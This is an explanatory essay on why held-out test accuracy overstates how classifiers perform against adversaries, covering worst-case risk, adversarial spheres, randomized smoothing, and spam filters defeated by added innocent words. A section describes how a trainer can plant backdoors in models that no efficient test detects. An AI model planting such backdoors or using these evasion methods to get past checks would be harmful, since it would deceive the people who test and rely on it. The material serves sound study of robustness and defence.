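# Why held-out test sets overstate the performance of a classifier whose inputs an adversary controls

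## What a held-out test set measures and what an adversary changes

A classifier is a program that assigns inputs to categories. Email providers use classifiers to separate spam from ordinary mail, antivirus companies use them to recognise malicious software, and lenders use them to predict which applicants will repay. Developers usually build a classifier by machine learning. They gather examples whose correct category, or label, they already know, and a training algorithm adjusts the classifier until its answers match those labels as closely as possible. They set aside some of the examples as a held-out test set, which they use only to score the finished classifier. The share of test examples that the classifier labels correctly is its clean accuracy, "clean" because nobody altered the examples in response to the classifier. Hardt (2025) calls this division of the data the "one simple trick"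 on which machine learning depends, in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*.

A held-out test set works well for estimating accuracy on inputs that nobody has a reason to change. It works much less well when the sender wants a particular answer. Spammers want their mail delivered and malware authors want their programs to run, so they choose or alter what they send to get that decision. A classifier with 99% accuracy on the test set can fail on nearly all of these inputs, because the 99% estimates its accuracy only on inputs drawn from the same distribution as the test set.

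### The assumption behind the score

A classifier's score on its training examples is a poor measure of how it will do on new ones, because the classifier depends on the examples used to score it. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (Seldin, 2025) gives an extreme case, a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example. Every training example is its own nearest neighbour, so the training error is zero, however badly the classifier does on new examples. Replacing a held-out example with a fresh one from the same source, meaning the same collection and sampling procedure, would not change the classifier. On average, therefore, the held-out error equals the error on future inputs from that source.

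This reasoning depends on the assumption that the training examples, the test examples and the future inputs are all independent draws from one fixed probability distribution. *SoK* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016), a survey of security in machine learning, stresses that the assumption must hold in deployment as well as in the experiment.

Where it holds, the score comes with a guarantee. Each test example behaves like the toss of a biased coin that lands on "wrong" with probability equal to the true error rate. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits how far the average of m such tosses can stray from that rate. The chance that the test error differs from the true error by t or more is at most

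2 exp(−2mt²).

Setting this chance equal to δ and solving for t gives a margin of √(ln(2/δ) / 2m), which appears in the hold-out bound in *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021). With 10,000 test examples and δ = 0.05, ln(2/δ) is about 3.69, and the margin is √(3.69 / 20,000), or about 0.0136. A classifier that errs on 2% of the test set has a true error rate between about 0.6% and 3.4%, with 95% confidence. A normal approximation gives a slightly smaller margin. *Generalization in Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, uses one to get a margin of one percentage point from the same number of examples.

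The formula does not depend on the classifier's design or the kind of input, so it applies equally to spam, software and photographs. A million test examples would shrink the margin to 0.14 percentage points, but that margin would still apply only to the error rate on the distribution the examples were drawn from.

### Clean risk and worst-case risk

Write D for the distribution, x for an input, y for its correct label and f(x) for the classifier's answer. The clean risk is

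P[f(x) ≠ y],

the chance of an error on a random draw from D. A held-out test set estimates this quantity. For an adversary we need a different one. Let U(x) be the set of inputs into which the attacker could turn x, including x itself. The worst-case risk is

P[some x′ in U(x) makes f(x′) ≠ y],

the share of examples for which at least one permitted change produces an error. *Realizable Learning is All You Need* (2021) expresses the same idea as an average, over D, of the largest loss anywhere in U(x). If the attacker can change nothing, U(x) contains only x and the two risks coincide, a special case that *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) uses to recover ordinary learning theory. Otherwise the worst-case risk can be larger, and the gap can fill almost the whole range from 0 to 1.

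*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a classification problem simple enough to check by hand. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal chance. One feature equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. Each of d further features is random noise with standard deviation 1, centred on ηy, where η is small, so any one of them carries almost no information about y. If d is 10,000 and η is 0.03, the average of these weak features is centred on 0.03y, and averaging reduces the standard deviation to 0.01. A classifier that reports the sign of this average is wrong only when the noise shifts it by more than three standard deviations in the wrong direction, which happens about 0.13% of the time.

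An attacker who can shift each feature by up to 0.06, a small amount compared with noise of size 1, can push every weak feature against the label. This moves the centre of the average from 0.03y to −0.03y. The classifier is then right only about 0.13% of the time, so its worst-case risk is near 1 even though its clean risk is near 0.

A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack, since a shift of 0.06 cannot turn +1 into −1. A developer who compared the two classifiers on a held-out test set would choose the one whose accuracy collapses under attack. Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with at least 99% clean accuracy on this problem has at most 19% accuracy under attack.

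They chose the distribution to make the point, and real data need not have this structure. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, proved a result for every classifier, though again for special data, namely uniformly random strings of n bits. If a classifier errs on 1% of the strings, an attacker who may flip on the order of √n bits can raise the error to 50%. For strings of 10,000 bits, √n is 100, so flipping one bit in a hundred is enough, give or take a constant factor. The figure does not carry over to emails and photographs, which are nothing like uniformly random strings. Still, the result shows that a large gap can arise without any flaw peculiar to one classifier.

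### The threat model

Worst-case risk is undefined until somebody specifies U, the map from each input x to the permitted changes U(x), and the mathematics does not supply that map. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026), a learning theory paper, still takes it as part of the problem definition. In practice the map has to come from a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change, and what resources the attacker has.

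*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) examines what attackers want and what they can change in a range of real settings. Someone illegally streaming a pay-per-view boxing match can get past a copyright detector by cropping the picture or re-filming a television screen, because viewers will put up with it. A malware author can rewrite a program freely, as long as it still runs and does its damage. Neither attacker is limited to the tiny pixel changes that most research on defending image classifiers then allowed, and Gilmer and colleagues could not find a compelling real case in which an attacker would be. They also asked whether the attacker can inspect the model's internals or only send it inputs and see its outputs, and whether the attacker or the defender moves first.

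Even the worst-case risk can understate the danger, because it is an average over examples, each with the worst change applied. Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, points out that some attackers can choose the example too. If the worst-case risk is 5%, such an attacker can start with one of the 5% of examples on which an attack succeeds.

### Three ways to break the link

The easiest attack uses an error the classifier already makes. Suppose a mail filter catches 99% of malicious messages, as measured accurately on a held-out test set. An attacker sends different malicious messages until one gets through. If the tries are independent and each has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 63% for 100 tries and 95% for 300. The attacker then sends copies of the message that worked. A fixed filter classifies identical messages identically,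 so it catches none of the copies. Every message in this attack could have come from the test distribution, but the attack violates the assumption that each input is drawn independently of the last.

Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which an attacker tries inputs until the classifier gets one wrong, then repeats that input. Goodfellow calculated the effect when one attacker sends 10,000 inputs to a classifier with a 2% error rate on clean data. The attacker needs about 50 tries to find a mistake and repeats it for the other 9,950, so the total error rate is about 99.5%. Keeping that total to 5% would require an error rate on clean data of roughly one in 10,000.

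Better clean accuracy therefore makes the attacker search longer. If the mail filter missed 0.1% of malicious messages instead of 1%, the attacker would need about 3,000 tries for a 95% chance of success. How much this helps the defender depends on what the attacker risks with each try. In Goodfellow's examples, a person who tries to get past a guard and a face-recognition camera risks arrest at each attempt, whereas a person who uploads fake images from anonymous accounts can test a detector with impunity and needs only one image that passes. The defender could also refuse any input that has appeared before. Goodfellow finds that this works against exact copies, but the attacker can respond with small variations, and two legitimate users may well submit the same email.

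Treating the tries as independent can make the estimated success rate too high or too low. Suppose the filter misses 1% of malicious messages because it misses every message of one rare type. A sender who has only other types would never get through, while a sender who has that type would get through on the first try. An attacker who learns from each rejection should also succeed more often than the formula predicts. Experiments with repeated attacks on AI agents measure the success rate directly, so they do not need to assume independence.

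Other attackers look for errors in places where the test set has no examples. Suppose a group of inputs makes up one millionth of D. The chance that 10,000 random test examples include even one of them is about 1%, so the classifier could be wrong about the entire group with no visible effect on its score. Papernot and colleagues describe the extreme case. Because test accuracy estimates an average, a classifier can reach 100% and still be wrong throughout a region that has probability zero under D. An attacker can construct inputs on purpose, however rare they are under D. A larger test set does little to fix this. In one synthetic problem, 20 million random test points showed no errors, but researchers found some by searching for them.

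An attacker can also change the distribution of inputs in response to the model. Spammers who notice that the filter blocks a certain style of message stop writing in that style, and the mail that arrives no longer resembles the mail in the test set. Any such difference between training data and the data a model meets in use is called distribution shift, and it happens without adversaries too. Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot (2018), in *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs*, mention a model that works poorly because its users have a different camera from the one that took the training images. Unlike a change of camera, an adversary deliberately moves the inputs toward whatever the classifier gets wrong, and can move them again after the developer retrains it.

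### Testing on collected attacks

A developer might reply that the test set should contain attacks. The developer would collect messages that real attackers have sent, hold some of them out of training, and match the mix of messages that arrives in practice.

If attackers do not adapt, a defender can improve a classifier by training it on samples of their attacks. Gilmer and colleagues observe that any attack procedure that does not depend on the defender's model amounts to a fixed distribution of inputs, which the defender can sample. They cite, as an example of sensible work, a spam filter that Sculley, Wachman and Brodley designed to withstand deliberate misspellings, a common trick among spammers at the time. The filter could still make errors in the worst case, but it addressed an attack that spammers were actually using.

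The advice fails once the attacker uses the model to find attacks. Attacks found by probing a particular classifier follow a distribution that depends on that classifier, and that distribution did not exist when the developer collected the data. A static attack set is a fixed list of attacks compiled before the system existed or without reference to it, so its attacks were designed for other systems with other weaknesses. A system may score well on the list because it resists attacks in general, or because none of the attacks targeted it. To tell which, the tester needs an adaptive attack, in which the attacker builds or revises inputs against the particular system under test.

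An adaptive test can also produce a score that is too good, particularly when the people who run it also built the defence. Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot note that testing gives a "lower bound" on failures, while security needs an "upper bound". A tester who finds n bad inputs knows only that there are at least n. When an attack finds nothing, the system may be robust or the attack may be weak. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues devised a check for weak attacks in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*. They modified each defended model so that an error certainly existed within the attacker's reach, then ran the attack from the original evaluation to see whether it would find the error. The original evaluations of eleven of thirteen published defences failed this check.

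### Leakage and adaptation

Test scores can be inflated even without an adversary. One cause is leakage, which is information available in training or testing that would not be available, or would not hold, in use. Using a test set more than once is a form of leakage. Seldin describes a developer who dislikes the test result of one method, tries a neural network instead, and keeps the network because its test error is lower. Because the test set helped to choose the network, the network's score is biased, even if the developer still calls the data a test set. If 20 classifiers each have an independent 5% chance of a misleading score, the chance that at least one score is misleading is 64%. Dive into Deep Learning adds that the theoretical worst cases for reuse are bleak but may be too pessimistic about ordinary practice.

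Leakage can also come from how the developer assembled the data. If all the malicious messages come from one archive and all the harmless ones from another, formatting alone may be enough to predict the label, and a random split puts the same formatting into the test set. Formatting is then a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in one collection but is not part of what the label means. A random split also lets a classifier train on later examples and be tested on earlier ones, an advantage that no classifier has in use. When order matters, Seldin suggests training on the earlier examples and validating on the later ones.

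The held-out guarantee requires the classifier and the examples to be independent, and leakage and adaptation break that independence in different ways. When a developer reuses a test set, the classifier comes to depend on the examples, which makes the score wrong even if no adversary ever appears. An adversary who adapts chooses new examples in response to the classifier. The score can still be correct, as with the 99% mail filter, but it doesn't measure how the classifier performs on the traffic that the attacker sends.

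Leakage and adaptation require different checks. A fresh, carefully labeled sample of ordinary inputs from the place of use will expose most leakage, because the score will drop. If nobody has yet responded to the system, that sample will not expose adaptation, and someone has to attack the finished classifier to test for it. Many real evaluations have both problems, and a shortcut learned by the classifier can make adaptation easier. For example, if the classifier relies on formatting, a spammer can change the formatting without changing the rest of the message.

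## Two spheres: errors found where 20 million test points show none

Nobody knows exactly what distribution produced a collection of real emails or malware, so when a classifier fails under attack, it is hard to tell how much of the failure comes from the data. *Adversarial Spheres* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) avoids this problem by using a made-up distribution. The inputs are points in 500-dimensional space, half spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 around the origin and half over a sphere of radius 1.3. The classifier has to tell which sphere a point is on. A programmer could solve this in one line of code by comparing the point's distance from the origin with 1.15.

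The same random generator produces the training and test points, so the two sets differ only by chance, and no formatting reveals the label. Neither leakage nor distribution shift can therefore explain a failure.

### The search

Gilmer and colleagues trained a ReLU neural network with two hidden layers on 50 million points. In a ReLU network, each hidden unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. The trained network correctly classified all 20 million fresh test points, 10 million from each sphere. If its true error rate were above 1.5 in 10 million, a test of that size would have shown at least one error with 95% probability.

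They next searched for errors deliberately. They started from a random point that the network classified correctly, say one on the inner sphere, and computed the gradient, which here is the direction in which a small move most increases the probability the network gives to the wrong class. They took a small step in that direction. Such a step usually leaves the sphere, so they rescaled the point to its original length to put it back. They repeated this, computing a new gradient each time, until the network classified the point as "outer". The point's length is unchanged, so the correct class is still "inner". The final point is also exactly as probable under the data distribution as the starting point, because the distribution is uniform on each sphere.

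The search stopped an average of 0.18 from its starting point. Two random points on the inner sphere are typically about 1.41 apart, so a typical test point is nearly eight times closer to an error than to another random point. The nearest error may be even closer, since a gradient search can miss it.

The errors at 0.18 are on the spheres themselves, where the network was trained on 50 million examples. They therefore don't fit a popular explanation at the time, that such errors lie off the data, in regions that training never covered. Gilmer and colleagues also found errors in the gap between the spheres, on average 0.08 from the starting point, about half the distance to the ideal boundary.

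The effect depends on the number of dimensions. In two dimensions, the same kind of network, trained on only 100 points, made no visible errors on either circle. Above about 60 dimensions, the search found errors in every network trained in the experiments.

### Why the nearest error is so close

Part of the explanation is a theorem that holds for any classifier on this problem, however its developer built or trained it. Let p be the classifier's accuracy on the inner sphere and n the number of dimensions. The average distance from a random point on that sphere to the nearest misclassified point is at most of order

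Φ⁻¹(p) / √n,

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a normally distributed quantity falls with probability p. With n = 500, √n is about 22.4. At 99% accuracy Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33, and the distance is about 0.10. At one error in 10 million it is 5.20, and the distance is only about 0.23.

The proof begins with the set of errors that, for a given error rate, stays as far as possible from the rest of the sphere. Figiel, Lindenstrauss and Milman showed in 1977 that this set is a cap, the region around one pole. Scattering the errors only brings them closer to more points. The remaining step is to calculate how far a typical point is from a cap.

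In 500 dimensions, a cap containing 1% of the sphere's surface is close to most points on the sphere. The squares of a point's 500 coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate is only about 1/√500, or 0.045, in size. If one coordinate is height above the equator, heights are roughly normally distributed with standard deviation 0.045, and nearly the whole surface lies in a thin band around the equator. A 1% cap begins at a height of 2.33 standard deviations, or 0.10, so a point on the equator is about 0.10 from its edge. On an ordinary sphere in three dimensions, a 1% cap begins at height 0.98, and a point on the equator is about 1.27 away from it.

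The distance to the nearest error grows very slowly as accuracy improves. To roughly double it from 0.10 to 0.21, a developer would have to cut the error rate from 1% to less than 2 in a million.

Gilmer and colleagues compared three architectures, the largest with over 29 million parameters, at many points during training. While the error rates were still high enough to measure, each network's average distance to an error was close to the limit set by a single cap. The match is looser for the finished network, which made no observed errors. A cap at an average distance of 0.18 would cover about 0.003% of the inner sphere and would have produced about 300 errors among the 10 million test points there. The network's errors are therefore closer to typical points than its error rate requires, presumably because they are spread out rather than gathered at one pole.

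### How far the theorem carries

The theorem is about spheres, so Gilmer and colleagues tested whether anything similar could hold for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels per image. They looked for a set that contains 1% of the images but is far from the rest, and built one from the 1% of images that lie furthest along the direction in which the images vary most. The average distance from an image to this set was 6.59. An ordinary network with 0.7% error had errors at an average distance of 1.3, and a network trained to resist attacks had 1.4% error with errors at an average distance of 5.0.

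So a 1% error rate on MNIST does not imply that errors are nearby. The second network made twice as many mistakes as the first, but its mistakes were almost four times as far away. The distance of 5.0 is probably an overestimate, because the search may have missed closer mistakes. At least for digits, the distance depends heavily on training.

Nagarajan and Kolter found that a network trained on two concentric spheres misclassified every training point once they moved it straight across to the other sphere. Bachmann, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Hofmann (2021), in *Uniform Convergence, Adversarial Spheres and a Simple Remedy*, traced this to the dataset together with an architecture that relied on a point's direction instead of its length. Increasing the output bias, a constant the network adds to its final result, removed the problem. This failure differs from the one Gilmer and colleagues studied,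 but it is a good reason not to treat every oddity of the spheres as a general fact about neural networks.

The comparison between sampling and searching depends much less on the geometry. Twenty million random points revealed no errors, yet a gradient search could reach some from an ordinary starting point. This can happen wherever errors are rare and the attacker can tell which changes bring an input closer to an error.

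### A certificate read off the parameters

For a simpler network, Gilmer and colleagues could find out whether any errors existed without sampling or searching. Its hidden units square their inputs, and after some algebra its decision depends on the sum

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀²,

where the z's are the coordinates of the input after a rotation and the α's are 500 coefficients fixed by the network's parameters. If the sum exceeds 1 the network answers "outer", and otherwise "inner".

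On the inner sphere the squares add up to 1, so the sum is a weighted average of the coefficients. It can exceed 1 only if some coefficient does, and in that case the network misclassifies the point on that coefficient's axis. On the outer sphere the squares add up to 1.3², or 1.69, so the network makes an error there exactly when some coefficient is below 1/1.69, about 0.59. The network is therefore perfect if and only if all 500 coefficients lie between 1/1.69 and 1.

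A check like this is a certificate, which is a proof, computed from the model, that the model classifies every input in a stated set correctly. This one covers infinitely many points by comparing 500 coefficients with two limits. When Gilmer and colleagues trained the network on a continuous supply of fresh points, every coefficient ended up in the allowed range. When they trained it on a fixed set of one million points (100,000, according to a figure caption in the paper), it again made no errors on 20 million test points, but 394 of the 500 coefficients were out of range. They estimated its error rate at about 10⁻¹¹.

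A network can have most of its coefficients wrong and still be so accurate because a random point's length is spread over all 500 axes, so the errors in the coefficients cancel. Suppose half the coefficients are 1.1 and half are 0.5, all of them out of range. Their average is 0.8, and for nearly every point on the inner sphere the sum is close to 0.8, well below 1. The normal approximation that Gilmer and colleagues use puts the error rate below 10⁻¹⁷ on both spheres. The approximation may be inaccurate for events this rare, but no test set could measure such a rate. An attacker needs only to shift the point's length toward the axes with coefficient 1.1. A typical point on the inner sphere is about 0.36 away from an error.

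Ordinary training does not correct this. In another run, the network started with all its coefficients in range and training continued. The average loss, which training is meant to reduce, kept falling on the test set, but after 1,000 steps the network had errors that a search could find. The average loss could fall without every coefficient staying in range.

### Randomized smoothing

Large image classifiers have no short list of coefficients to check. Some methods calculate how far a change in the input can spread through each layer. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) write in *Position* that these methods restrict how developers can design and train the network, and need more and more computation as it grows. Randomized smoothing avoids these problems by certifying a modified classifier instead of the original.

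Głuch and Urbanke (2019), in *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one*, describe the method, which turns any classifier f into a smoothed classifier. Given an image x, the smoothed classifier returns the label f is most likely to output for a copy of x with normally distributed noise (standard deviation σ) added to every pixel value.

If an attacker changes x slightly, the noisy copies of the new image overlap heavily with the noisy copies of the old one, so the share of each answer can move only so far. A big enough lead is safe. If the leading answer has a share of at least p₁ and the runner-up at most p₂, the smoothed classifier's answer stays the same for every change of size less than

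r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

Size here means the L2 distance, the square root of the sum of squared changes in pixel values. With σ = 0.5 and shares of 99% and 1%, r is about 1.16. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker who spread that change evenly over a 224 by 224 pixel colour image could alter each value by about 0.003, less than one step between the usual 256 brightness levels.

Nobody can compute the shares exactly for a large network, so the software estimates them from samples. *LipNeXt* (2026), which develops a competing method without random sampling, puts the number of network runs at thousands to tens of thousands per image. The chance that the certificate is wrong is typically kept below 0.1%.

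Protection shrinks quickly as the permitted change grows. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) lists results for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and measures the size of a change as the sum of absolute changes in pixel values. When a classifier was trained on noisy images and certified with a method developed by Yang and colleagues, 69.8% of test images were both correctly classified and certified against changes of up to 0.5, but only 29.2% against changes of up to 3.0. Without noise in training, the share was about 10% at every size, no better than guessing.

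These percentages still come from a held-out test set, so they apply only to images from the same source. For those images, they are a lower bound on accuracy against every attack within the radius, which testing a collection of attacks cannot provide.

A certificate also shows only that an answer is stable, so the answer may still be wrong. Cullen and colleagues imagine a classifier that gives every input the same answer with the same high confidence. Every input gets a certificate, even though the classifier is useless. For the same reason, an image that an attacker has already altered can receive a certificate for the wrong answer. A certificate also covers only changes that are small by the chosen measure. Rotating or shifting a picture slightly can change many pixel values a lot, and so can the cropping that video pirates use against copyright detectors.

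The noise can also reduce accuracy. Głuch and Urbanke give an example with two discs of radius 1 in the plane, centred at −2 and +2 on the horizontal axis. A classifier labels points inside the left disc "left" and all other points "right", so it makes no errors on points from the two discs. When σ is about 1.48 or more, most noisy copies of any point fall outside the left disc, so the smoothed classifier labels every point "right", which makes it perfectly robust but wrong half the time.

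### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

The errors described so far were accidents of training. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a trainer who creates them deliberately. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier that approves or refuses loans. The bank tests the classifier on held-out applications and finds it accurate. But the company has kept a secret key that lets it get any application approved by altering it very slightly, for instance in the last digits of the amount requested. The company can then sell this service to applicants.

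Goldwasser and colleagues call such a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the tampered classifier from an honestly trained one. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The result depends heavily on what the bank can examine.

In the black-box setting, the bank can only submit inputs and see answers. The result covers every classifier and assumes only that one-way functions exist, which is about the weakest assumption in cryptography. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to invert, and they are enough to build digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The tampered classifier behaves exactly like the original unless the input contains a valid signature, in which case a signature check overrides the answer. Without the key, nobody can feasibly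 find even one input on which the two classifiers differ. If one string in 2¹²⁸ passed the check, the chance of finding one among 20 million random strings would be about 6 in 10³². Seeing some altered applications does not help anyone forge another. A bank that could read the classifier's code might notice the signature check, because the construction does not hide it.

In the white-box setting, the bank sees everything, including the training data and all the network's weights, and still cannot detect the backdoor. This result is much narrower, covering two kinds of network with a single hidden layer, whose first-layer weights come from a random number generator. The company runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. For the first kind, which uses cosine units, the tampered numbers contain a faint periodic pattern along a secret direction. Telling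 them from untampered numbers would require solving problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that the proof assumes no efficient algorithm can solve in the worst case. For the second kind, which uses ReLU units, the proof instead assumes that finding a large hidden cluster in a random network of connections is hard on average.

Lattice problems also underlie much of the cryptography meant to withstand quantum computers, so researchers study them closely. In November 2026 Anthropic reported a new quantum algorithm for some lattice problems with extra algebraic structure. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, notes that Anthropic found no improved attack, quantum or classical, on mainstream systems built on unstructured lattices. The backdoor proof relies on unstructured lattices,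 so its assumption still stands.

The white-box backdoor is also weaker in use than the black-box one. The company activates it by adding the same secret quantity to every input, so anyone who sees one application before and after the change can activate it too. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) add in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that someone without the key to the cosine construction can efficiently find stronger attacks than the key provides. Their own construction works for a class of deep networks and gives the key holder a provably large advantage, and even unlimited computing power would barely help to detect it. But its key holder can only find very different inputs that produce almost the same output, whereas the key holder in Goldwasser and colleagues' work can change the answer to any input. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa's construction also needs a fixed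 random first layer and limits on how much the later layers can stretch or shrink differences.

Undetectable backdoors limit what can be certified. Suppose an honest training algorithm always produced classifiers with no errors near any input, and an efficient procedure could certify them. The procedure would have to reject the tampered version, which has an error near every input, so it could be used to distinguish the two versions. That is impossible if the backdoor is undetectable. In the black-box setting, this rules out certifying a classifier from its outputs alone. In the white-box setting, it rules out certifying these particular networks even from their weights. The quadratic network is not one of them, and checking its 500 coefficients remains valid.

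Smoothing avoids the obstacle because the bank no longer uses the company's classifier as delivered. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a form of smoothing removes the effect of changes much smaller than the noise, even if the company designed the classifier maliciously. But the bank has to know roughly how large the changes to the altered applications are. A company that knows the bank's noise level can plant a backdoor that uses larger changes, and enough noise to disable it may also ruin the classifier's decisions on honest applications.

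## Spam filters: senders who add innocent words

Only the researchers were looking for errors on the two spheres, but spam filters face attackers who earn their living from spam. *"In vivo" spam filtering*, an early description of the problem for data-mining researchers, gives two reasons why spam keeps changing. Products and scams go in and out of fashion, and senders alter their messages to get past the filter in use.

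Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) stated the second reason as a formal problem in *Adversarial Classification*. Naive Bayes filters had worked well until spammers learned to insert innocent words and break up suspicious ones with punctuation. Existing methods could track data that changed over time, but they did not allow for changes that depended on the classifier.

### A filter as a sum of word weights

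A naive Bayes filter gives each word a weight, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the share of spam messages that contain it to the share of legitimate messages that do. The weight is positive for words more common in spam and negative for words more common in legitimate mail. The filter adds up the weights of the words in a message, plus a starting value for how common spam is overall, and blocks the message if the total is above a threshold. Any filter that compares a weighted sum with a threshold is called linear.

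The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose spam and legitimate mail are equally common, so the starting value is 0. The threshold is 2, which corresponds to odds of about 7 to 1 that a message is spam. The sum includes only words that appear in the message, to keep it short.

| Word | Share of spam | Share of legitimate mail | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| refinance | 10% | 1% | +2.30 |
| click | 20% | 5% | +1.39 |
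| offer | 12% | 4% | +1.10 |
| meeting | 2% | 8% | −1.39 |
| attached | 3% | 9% | −1.10 |
| Thursday | 2% | 6% | −1.10 |

A message with the first three words scores 4.79, and the filter blocks it. If the sender adds the other three, the score falls to 1.20 and the message gets through, and the recipient can still read the offer to refinance. The method is called "naive" because it treats the words as independent within each category, so "meeting" counts as evidence of legitimate mail even when it has nothing to do with the rest of the message.

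### A game between filter and sender

Dalvi and colleagues modelled the contest as a game in which the sender incurs a cost for each change to a message and earns a reward for each spam delivered. The sender finds the lowest-cost set of changes that brings the score below the threshold, and makes them only if their total cost is less than the reward. In the simplest version, each added word costs 1 and a delivered spam is worth 20, so the sender can add about 20 words at most, starting with those that have the most negative weights. Dalvi and colleagues chose these costs themselves, whereas a later experiment in Kenya measured what it cost real people to change their behaviour.

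The filter's best response is to ask what a message looked like before the sender changed it. If A(x) is the message that the sender makes out of x, the probability that a piece of spam arrives in the form x′ is

P_A(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), summed over every x with A(x) = x′.

In the invented example, the ordinary filter puts the odds that the six-word message is spam at about 3.3 to 1, below the threshold. But if the sender always adds those three innocent words to a "refinance, click, offer" message, all such spam arrives in this form. Counting that disguised spam raises the odds to more than 200,000 to 1. The correction can also lower the odds. A message that looks like spam but would have been easy to disguise is probably legitimate, since a spammer would have disguised it.

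Dalvi and colleagues tested this on Ling-Spam, a collection of 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. In the setting where blocking a legitimate message counted as ten times as bad as delivering a spam, ordinary naive Bayes missed 94 spam messages and blocked 2 legitimate ones, an accuracy of 96.7%. Once the sender could add words, it missed all 481. Its accuracy was still 83.3% because most of the mail was legitimate, but a filter that delivered everything would have done slightly better. The adversary-aware filter missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail. When the sender replaced words with synonyms instead, the adversary-aware filter missed 164 spam messages and the ordinary filter missed 408.

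These results assume that the sender knows the filter's weights exactly but believes the developer is unaware of the attack. They also assume that the developer knows the sender's costs and expects the sender to play optimally, and that the training data contain no disguised spam. The adversary-aware filter therefore faced an attack aimed at its predecessor, and the 93 misses do not measure how well it would perform against a sender who had studied it.

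### Finding the words without seeing the weights

Spammers rarely know a filter's weights. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning* (2005), called the assumption of perfect knowledge unrealistic and studied how much an attacker could learn about a linear filter by sending it messages. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), they measured how many words an attacker would need to add to get spam past a filter, with and without such test messages.

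Lowd and Meek trained two linear filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled as spam or legitimate. One was naive Bayes, and the other was a maximum entropy filter, also known as logistic regression, which chooses its weights to separate the two categories as well as possible. They tested both on 10,000 messages sent to different users the following week. They set each filter to block 10% of legitimate mail, a high figure that they attributed partly to users' labelling mistakes. At that setting, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes.

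An attacker who cannot test messages has to guess which words to add. Random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, because spammers were already using them. Words that are common in ordinary English but rare in spam worked much better. The table shows how many words an attacker would need to add from the best list of each kind to get half of the blocked spam through.

| Attacker | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
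|---|---|---|
| Cannot query the filter | 112 words | 149 words |
| Queries until it has enough good words | 59 words (3,083 queries) | 20 words (4,262 queries) |
| Queries to find the best words | 29 words (61,982 queries) | 9 words (68,987 queries) |

The figures in the first row make the attack look somewhat easier than it is. News articles gave the best word list against naive Bayes, but the attacker needed 735 words from the same source against the maximum entropy filter, and an attacker who cannot query the filter cannot find out which source to use.

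A developer choosing by the held-out test set would have picked the maximum entropy filter over naive Bayes, but an attacker who could query the filters needed only about a third as many words to beat it. Its higher accuracy came with some very large weights. The most negative weight supplied 63% of the change in score that a typical blocked message needed to get through, compared with 13% for naive Bayes. When Lowd and Meek trained the maximum entropy filter to keep its weights smaller, attackers needed 60% to 100% more words, but the filter was still easier to beat than naive Bayes.

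Whether 60,000 queries are worth sending depends on the size of the target. Lowd and Meek consider 100,000 test messages reasonable for getting 10 million emails through, but even 10,000 may be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts.

### Why the old score does not move

The held-out score stays correct under all of these attacks, as it did for the mail filter that caught 99% of malicious messages. A developer who reran the test during an attack would get the same result.

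As more spammers add innocent words, the test set represents a smaller share of incoming mail. On Ling-Spam, naive Bayes caught about 80% of unaltered spam and none of the spam with added words. If half of all spam had added words, the filter would catch about 40% of spam, and if all of it did, the filter would catch none. The test set doesn't show how much of the spam a filter receives has been altered.

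### Retraining

The obvious defence is to retrain the filter on the new spam, and Lowd and Meek found no other that worked. A filter could check for lists of unrelated words, but a spammer can hide the words in plausible sentences. It could give random results some of the time, but an attacker can repeat each query and average the results.

To test retraining, researchers added words to spam one at a time, from lists of 1,000 innocent words, until each message got through or had 100 extra words. Under this attack, the naive Bayes filter blocked 63% to 87% less spam, and the maximum entropy filter blocked over 99% less. The researchers then retrained each filter with 5,000 more messages, in which the spam contained the added words, and tested it on another 5,000. Both filters again blocked at least 99.8% as much spam as before the attack, and did just as well on spam without added words.

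Retraining therefore works well against words the attacker has already used. But the experiment favoured retraining, because the new attacks drew on the same word lists as the retraining examples. Lowd and Meek also used results on test data to choose how heavily to weight those examples, which is a mild form of leakage.

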